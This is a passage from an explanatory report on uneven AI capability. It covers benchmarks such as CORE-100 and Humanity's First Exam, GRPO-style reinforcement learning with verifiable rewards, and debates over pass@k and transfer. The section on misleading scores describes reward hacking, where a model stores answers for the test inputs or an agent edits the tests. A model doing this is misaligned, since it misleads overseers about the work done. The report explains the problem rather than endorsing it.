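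Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 from such pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns an item too heavy to carry home into one that anyone could carry. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better choice in each version. They define "selectivity" as how often a model takes the cautious option when the hidden requirement applies, minus how often it takes that option when the requirement is gone. A model that always answers "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect model gets 1 − 0 = 1.

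Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of the trials where it didn't, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The raters scored about 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their agreement determined which questions were kept. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, by a very small margin. Opus 4.6 ranked first under ordinary scoring, which uses only the questions where the requirement applies, but fourth under paired scoring.

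All ten models erred more often by imagining a requirement than by missing one, which someone asking for advice might find fussy but harmless. They did worse on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. Li and colleagues call this a "presence" constraint. The models together chose correctly in 73% of these trials, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said drive only 46% of the time on average.

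In an earlier, larger set of 500 prompts by the same researchers, 14 models also did worst on presence questions, with 61.5% accuracy compared with 82% to 93% on the others. The results also confirm that a stronger distracting detail lowers accuracy. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy was 70% with a strong cue, such as a very short distance, and 84% with a weak one.

The table compares the famous question with the 16 presence scenarios in CORE-100, which Li and colleagues ran in July 2026. A dash means the test did not include the model.

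| Model | Car wash, ten runs in February (Wunderlich) | Car wash, one answer by June (Opper) | Presence questions, July (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | Drive | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Drive | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | Walk | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | – | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | Walk | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | – | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | Walk | 47% |
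| GPT-5.5 | – | Drive | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | Walk | – |
| Grok 4 | 10 | Walk | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 | Drive | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | Walk | – |

Several models that do badly on the car wash question do well on similar ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro recommends walking in Opper's poll but is right 96% of the time on presence questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 10 on the car wash question but 69% on presence questions. The car wash question probably spread because models fail it unusually often. GPT-5.4 is more worrying because it was right less than half the time on a whole family of such questions, while it was good enough at programming to run inside Codex. None of these tests covers the GPT-6 generation.

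### Whether better prompts help

If models have the relevant knowledge and merely fail to use it, a reminder should be enough. Wu and colleagues report that short added instructions close much of the gap on their trap questions. But every question in their collection contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Instructions that made a model object more often, whether or not a question contained a trap, would therefore seem to fix the problem.

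Li and colleagues checked for this by using their pairs to test three instructions on four models: think step by step, list what must be true for the goal to succeed, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 tests showed a statistically significant improvement, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal down. Half of the estimates were slightly negative. Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when a requirement applied, but it led the model to treat nonexistent requirements as real about five percentage points more often.

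The same instruction had appeared to work on the older set of 500 prompts. It raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a hidden requirement, the group the instruction was supposed to fix, so its overall gain came entirely from the other prompts.

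A fourth instruction, which told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing, harmed performance. The share of trials in which DeepSeek R1 invoked absent requirements rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Stating the missing fact works better, at least for the models that tend to miss it. Adding a clause that states the fact, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. For the stronger models, the difference was at most 7 points. This doesn't help users much, because anyone who thinks to mention that the car is at home has already solved the problem.

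Li and colleagues did not vary the reasoning setting, and telling a model to think step by step is not the same as giving it a larger reasoning budget. The Grok pairs in Opper's tests suggest that the setting matters a lot, but they are only a handful of answers to one question.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

One riddle, or even a hundred, can't show how uneven a model is overall. For that one needs scores on very different tasks and some way to compare them, since 13 points on a mathematics exam and 41% on a set of visual puzzles aren't in the same units. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose human performance as the common scale. They take a model's score on a task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another:

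z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 0 means average human performance, 2 means far above most people, and −1 means worse than about five people in six. Morris and colleagues cut off extreme values, for example at 3 and −3, so that one superhuman result doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The standard deviation of that list is the model's jaggedness index, J, which is 0 if the model is equally good or equally bad at everything.

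The paper's worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the mathematics, where human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z is 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, where humans averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z is −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z values, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z is slightly higher on the mathematics, at 2.29, and much higher on the puzzles, at 0.47. Its J is 0.91, so the newer model is both better and smoother. On the car wash question in February, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 out of 10 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 out of 10.

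Morris and colleagues make clear that this is an illustration, not a finding about AI in general. It covers only two tasks, and a different pair could easily have made the newer model look more jagged. The human comparison group also differs between the tasks, because people who enter mathematics competitions are not average adults.

The cut-off creates another problem as models improve. Once a model's mathematics score is three standard deviations above the human average, further progress doesn't raise its z, so J can fall even as the real gap between mathematics and everything else grows. On very easy tasks, a model can do well and still get the lowest possible z. If people average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, a model that scores 92% gets a z of −3. For questions that nearly everyone gets right, counting the failures directly may be clearer.

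Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive, and measuring whole products as well as bare models. Either would directly test Karpathy's first explanation, because a free user and a Codex subscriber might perceive very different profiles even when the underlying models are similar.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google counted the failures on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam*, for which they collected 544 questions that people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

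The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers wrote the originals in May and June and kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and embarrassing to get wrong.

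They then tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers on one try, and the five best models got 96% to 98%. A generous score gives credit for a family if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts, and all five got 100%. The strict score gives credit only if the model solves every variation on every attempt, and the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the top model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

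If the strict score requires four attempts at each of four variations, a model must answer correctly sixteen times in a row to pass a family. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only 61% of families. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster. The leading models get most families right every time and repeatedly fail a few, about 19 of the 136 on average for the top five and about 10 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

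In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps, because small risks add up. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 23 steps without an error is just under half. But that calculation also assumes that errors are random and that the model can't go back and correct them. An agent may do far better if its work consists of things the model always gets right, and may fail much sooner if its work depends on something the model does badly, such as reading positions off a diagram.

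Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% involve a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involve counting separate objects. The exam leans towards vision, with images in 316 of its 544 questions (58%), but the share of errors that are visual is higher still.

The exam is weaker evidence about failures like the car wash question, because only 16 of its questions test common sense and physical reasoning. Models also take it without tools, so an agent that can enlarge part of a photograph might count the mugs better than these scores suggest. The standard for "easy" is also loose, since the researchers describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete. The car wash question would meet that standard too, with 71.5% of people answering it correctly. However, 432 of the exam's questions are private, so it is hard for a developer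 to fix the answers one by one, as may have happened with the r's in "strawberry".

People have more or less lost their advantage over AI models on text-based trick questions. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since crossed out the statement that people outperform every model tested. The human average comes from nine people, so a two-point gap means little.

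### How much a better model buys

Humanity's First Exam supports Karpathy's claim about access. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including both frontier models and models built for speed, and the models' strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Someone who judges AI by a model near the bottom of that range will often see it fail simple questions, while someone using GPT-6.2 Astra will see this only occasionally. They would disagree about AI because they use different models, as Karpathy argued.

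The stronger version of the April contrast, that the best models can restructure a code base yet still fail the silliest questions, is now overstated. It was a fair description of GPT-5.4 on presence questions. By November, the five leading models answered nearly all of a set of easy questions correctly on the first try, even though the researchers had picked the originals because models failed them. The remaining problem is smaller but more awkward, because a user who has watched a model answer ninety-odd easy questions correctly has little reason to check the next answer.

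Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved answers on text and symbols much more than on images. Turning up the reasoning setting should therefore help more with a wordy riddle than with counting coffee mugs in a photograph. Like the car wash question, the mug count has one right answer that a program could check, so difficulty of scoring is unlikely to be what keeps models from learning to count the mugs.

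## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours code and mathematics

RLVR lets a model practise without anyone marking its work. The training software does this by repeating a short cycle thousands of times.

### One training step

Suppose the software asks a model eight times to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The model picks each word partly at random, so the eight solutions differ, and some only check whether the year divides by four. A program runs every solution on the same unit tests, say for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Solutions that only check for divisibility by four fail on 1900, which was not a leap year. A solution that passes all four tests gets 1, and any other gets 0. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the passing solutions become slightly more likely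 and the failing ones slightly less, without anyone showing the model a correct solution.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for all the solutions in that task's group. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where it is part of a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a task, but GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In the 2024 paper, a trained scoring model still supplied the rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept the formula but set the rewards for mathematics and code by fixed rules, comparing the final answer with the known one or running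 the program against test cases.

If two of the eight solutions pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of passes.

| Solutions that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
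|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The formula strongly reinforces a lone success, partly because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers get the same score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias and describes a later variant that omits the division. In that variant, however, a single success in eight tries gets a weight of only 0.875, although a rare success on a hard task may be the most useful to learn from.

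Every word of a solution gets the same advantage. If a passing program contains a pointless loop, the update makes the loop more likely too. This effect should partly cancel out over many tasks, since pointless loops also appear in programs that fail. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, far more than a team of people could practically have marked.

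### Tasks that teach nothing

When all eight solutions pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. (The formula would give 0/0 in either case, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator.) The leap-year task would therefore be useless for training a frontier model, which would presumably get it right every time.

Task difficulty therefore has to match the model's ability and rise as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system, found that the number of tasks with only correct answers kept growing during training, leaving fewer to learn from. The system discards tasks on which every attempt gets the same score and samples others until the batch is full. This can take a lot of computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model with success rate p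 needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average to produce at least one pass and one failure. That is 3 attempts if p is 50%, but 100 if p is 1% or 99%.

Some tasks are, or appear to be, too hard for a model to solve at all. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small model called Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems on all 64 attempts. Eight attempts would be too few to reliably label a problem unsolvable, because a model that solves it 5% of the time will fail all eight about two times in three. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable and found that models improved on them at roughly a third of the normal rate.

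Training on easier tasks can help models learn harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Models trained on a smooth range of lengths learned the short multiplications first, then longer ones. When there were large gaps between the lengths, they made no progress on the long multiplications for long periods, and sometimes never did.

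The car wash question shows why a model needs more than a checkable answer to learn from practice. GPT-5 got the question right seven times out of ten in Opper's February test, so it could have learned from practising it. Many of the 33 models that scored 0 would have received a reward of zero on every attempt, and the formula would not have changed them.

### What a task needs

Karpathy argued in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability* that someone forecasting in the 1980s how computers would affect jobs should have asked whether a person could specify the task exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he thought it better to ask whether a computer can verify the result, because this determines how much a model can "practice". He wrote that the environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable,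 so that an automatic process can score each one.

Programming easily meets all three conditions. The software deletes the failed program, restores the original files and runs the tests again, often within seconds. Mathematics also meets them, as long as the problem has a definite answer or the proof is in a language that a proof-checking program can read. Many other activities meet only some of the conditions. A drug trial has a measurable result but takes years, and a negotiation with a real landlord can't start again.

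A model can produce a thousand answers in a few minutes to a question such as "Should I move back to my home town to look after my father?", but the person can follow only one of them, the result may take years to show, and nobody will find out how the alternative would have gone. A developer can reward the answer that a model judge prefers, but the judge's preference measures how good the advice sounds.

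Karpathy wrote that progress on tasks that can't be verified has to come from imitation or, "fingers crossed", from generalisation. Of the tasks he listed as lagging behind, creative and strategic work fit this explanation well, but tasks that combine real-world knowledge and common sense fit it less well, as the car wash question showed.

### When a passing score misleads

A unit test covers only the cases somebody thought of. If the leap-year tests included only 2023 and 2024, the divide-by-four rule would pass, and training would make the wrong program more likely. At Sequoia, Karpathy gave a real example of code with this kind of flaw, from building MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus. His agent credited purchases by matching the customer's payment email address to their login address. That works for any test customer with a single address, but someone with two could pay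 without being credited.

Checking only the final answer has a similar weakness in mathematics, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read through the correct answers to some of the hardest problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A model trained with RLVR answered six of them correctly, but for two of those, none of its solutions contained valid reasoning.

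A model can also pass the tests without attempting the task. It might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers or, if it is an agent with access to the files, edit the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. The formula can't prevent it, because a reward of 1 produces the same advantage whether the model solved the task or cheated.

Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than scores from trained models, though Karpathy's description of them as "non-gameable" in his 2025 review is too strong. DeepSeek's researchers avoided trained scoring models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. When they later used such scores for general helpfulness, they did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training risked the same problem. Besides being easy to mark, code and mathematics therefore let a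 developer train against a good test for much longer before the score stops reflecting the quality of the model's answers.

Code that passes its tests without gaming them can still be poor in ways the tests don't measure. Karpathy told the Sequoia audience that agents' code can be bloated, repetitive and brittle: "It works, but it is gross." He suspected that the training included no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. When he asked models to keep simplifying microGPT, his deliberately minimal program for training a language model, they couldn't.

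R1-Zero had a comparable fault. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which did not lower its reward as long as the answer was right. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly. A developer could similarly penalise long or repetitive code, though a model might respond by squeezing everything into a few unreadable lines.

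### Whether the training adds ability

The formula can only strengthen solutions that the model has already produced at least once. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Their evidence is usually pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a success rate of p on a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries.

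Yue and colleagues compared open-weight models before RLVR (the base models) and after it. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them when both had enough tries. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. The same pattern appeared in code, where lucky guesses can hardly explain it because a random program almost never passes every test. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, increased the number of problems the model could solve.

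The crossing of the two curves has since turned out to be less general than it looked. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-tested nine public models under the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically significant crossing, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of tests. The length limit also distorted the results, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did show a real crossing, at between about 10 and 60 tries, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss.

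Yang also found that training can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard at first. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems became easier on average, and the losses at high k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

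Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to training for too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through their training data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

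The total number of problems a model can solve may therefore fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary training the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost more problems than it gained. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With the group-relative formula, the model would have learned nothing from those problems. But Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, so even eight failures presumably push the model towards trying something else. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that training only on hard problems steadily raised success on those the base model couldn't solve, but the model forgot how to solve some that the base model could.

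Better evidence of new ability comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from a model's training every solution of the form A/B + C and every longer solution built on it. The model still learned to use the pattern. The base model could write such expressions but hardly ever used them on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only in a model that already had the separate skills. If a model had already memorised the combined task, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable, and the version without that training matched it within 32 tries.

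Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue for the more modest view. In their experiment, first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the 94.5% starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge. They also trained simple detectors to find planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. These worked about equally well throughout training, so the model apparently had not become better at representing mistakes. But the rise in pass@256 slightly supports the other side, since Yue and colleagues would have expected a fall.

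On this evidence, RLVR mostly turns rare successes into common ones, and it can build new skills when a model already has the parts. Most of these experiments used small models, and Yue and colleagues suggested that larger training runs, or tasks with many steps, might give different results. For someone using Codex, the distinction may not matter much. A programmer usually wants one working result, and an increase from 14 to 105 successes in 128 tries means the tool works most of the time. The lost problems matter more if an agent makes many attempts and keeps whichever passes the tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts are most valuable on problems a model rarely solves, though its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

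### How high the peaks are

The clearest peak is in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of 350 original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a correct final answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0, as in RLVR. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a starting score of 2.0%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 model included, rising to 40.7% by the end of 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

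Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 76.8% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the median forecaster expected 62% by the end of 2025, and the best result was 82%. Scores on OSWorld, which tests models on simple tasks on an ordinary computer, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the same forecasting period. A program can also check those tasks, so the rise fits the idea that checkability matters more than whether a task is technical.

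Benchmarks can only cover tasks whose answers can be scored, so these figures are biased towards Karpathy's explanation. An equal improvement in giving advice would be harder to measure. Karpathy said in his 2025 review that he had lost trust in benchmarks for the related reason that developers can train on tasks very similar to those in the test. Some evidence comes from outside benchmarks, though. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Part of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to mention that they used AI.

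### How much of this is due to RLVR

R1-Zero shows the effect of reinforcement learning unusually clearly, because DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model without first training the model on worked solutions. First-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's size and pretraining data stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. R1-Zero also used more computing power per answer, because the training taught it to write much longer reasoning.

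Pretraining alone can also make a model especially strong in particular areas. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a small model scored 2.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After further pretraining on general text and then mathematical text, it scored 19.1%. With code in place of the general text, it scored 21.9%. Neither version used reinforcement learning. Karpathy gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributes the improvement largely to chess games that OpenAI added to the pretraining data.

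Credit is also hard to divide between pretraining and RLVR because RLVR depends on what pretraining supplies. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training succeeds if the base model chooses the right step often enough, and can otherwise reinforce the wrong one. R1-Zero would not have gained 62 points without RLVR, but the same training on a much weaker base model might have achieved very little.

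Karpathy argued that RLVR deserved most of the credit for progress in 2025 because models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs became much longer, using computing power that developers had meant for pretraining. No public before-and-after comparison like R1-Zero's seems to exist for the models behind the 2026 results. Better pretraining, larger models or more reasoning per answer could explain much of the rise from 40.7% to 94% on FrontierMath, and nobody outside the companies can say how much.

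This training can also make a model more uneven. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's narrow focus on reasoning tasks limited its ability in writing and general question answering. The company addressed this in R1 by adding other kinds of training.

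## Whether gains in code and mathematics carry over to writing and advice

Karpathy describes models that excel at technical work and improve more slowly elsewhere. This gap will last only while training on code and mathematics does little to improve writing and advice, and while writing and advice lack good rewards of their own. A company that could reliably score a letter could train its model on letters directly.

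### Training on mathematics and testing on other things

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open-weight reasoning models. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The models differed in too many ways to show why, so the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and others by fine-tuning them to imitate complete solutions from a stronger model.

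The training method made a large difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's long reasoning lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, the reinforcement-learning model stayed at about 70%, but the fine-tuned model dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%.

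Huan and colleagues' headline figure of 29% overstates how much gains in mathematics carried over to tasks that need little reasoning. The figure is a model's average relative gain on four tests, covering conversation, common sense, following instructions and factual checking, divided by its average relative gain on mathematics. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The relative gains on the other three tests were 1%, 9% and 14%, and without CoQA the figure would be about 5%.

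In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems using reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' scores before and after this training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
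| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Calling a tool correctly (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on common sense and tool use. Qwen also got worse at following instructions and avoiding false answers, although it had improved slightly at both in the 2025 experiment. A single training run is therefore poor evidence for or against transfer.

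Cheng and colleagues think the training mainly changes which approach a model chooses. In 16 attempts at a problem, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different approaches before the training and 2.66 after it. An approach that works on mathematics problems becomes more likely on any request that resembles them, which helps only if the approach suits the new task. When a prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen correctly made one tool call. The trained version made the same call, but failed because it then invented an exchange and repeated the call.

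These tests still aren't much like asking for advice. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, several times on 5,000 prompts, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of reward but keeping the training method the same. Some versions earned a reward for a correct final answer. Others earned a score from a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences between answers. The last two columns of the table show how often, on open-ended requests, a judge preferred the model's replies over another model's.

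| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Correct answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
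| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics practice raised an untrained base model's conversation score on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.3% to 29.9%, though 4.3% is a very low starting point. Conversation practice raised the same model's score to 61.2%. More checkable questions did not close the gap, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%.

Karpathy's assumption of limited transfer therefore held in only one direction, since practising conversation improved mathematics and code almost as much as practising mathematics did. Conversation practice probably isn't the way to reach the highest performance in those subjects, because mathematics practice was still better on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%), and these runs lasted only 60 rounds, far fewer than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The judge was also a language model, so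 conversation practice may partly have taught the model to produce answers that other models rate highly. Length and formatting explain little of the gap in conversation scores. After correction for both, the Arena-Hard scores were 77.0% for conversation practice and 62.8% for mathematics practice.

Gains seem to transfer better between tasks that call for the same way of working. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks for coding agents. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, including in two harnesses not used in training. The behaviours that changed were ones the training had rewarded.

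Yann Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team that handles the last stages of training, described a similar pattern in a 2026 interview that thetranscriptdesk transcribed as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He expects a model that is good at mathematics contests to be good at coding contests too, because both supply all the necessary information and ask for a definite result. But contest practice doesn't teach a model to find out what a client wants and which facts matter, as a consultant must. Dubois also says some skills conflict. A model trained to follow instructions exactly may edit the wrong file when the user mistypes a filename, whereas a person would notice the mistake.

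People asking for advice often leave out what matters most, as the car wash question does. According to Dubois, practice at handling vague requests should improve a model's advice more than further practice with equations would.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

Transfer looks stronger when finished models are compared. Epoch AI examined how similarly benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas rank the same models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model that leads in coding usually does well in other areas too.

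Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounts for about half of the variation, and all the main benchmarks contribute to it by similar amounts. SimpleBench, the set of everyday trick questions, contributes about as much as the coding and mathematics tests. This suggests that mistakes like the car wash one become rarer as models improve in general, even if nobody trains them on such questions.

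A strong common factor can still leave large gaps between tasks, because correlation measures whether scores rise together, not how high they are. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on code and 20, 25 and 30 on advice. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet the gap grows from 20 points to 50. Karpathy's claim is about this kind of gap, so Epoch AI's figures are compatible with his claim.

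The range of models also raises the correlations. Epoch AI warns that models from 2019 and 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. None of the twelve benchmarks that count most towards the common factor is mainly a test of writing or advice, so we cannot tell from the figures whether those skills improve with the rest. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the related criticism that a study can find the structure of ability only if its tests cover most of the relevant abilities. It notes that one earlier analysis of language models found a single factor and another found three.

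### Scoring advice with a checklist

Where no answer key exists, a developer can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a model judge check each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the results into a reward with this formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

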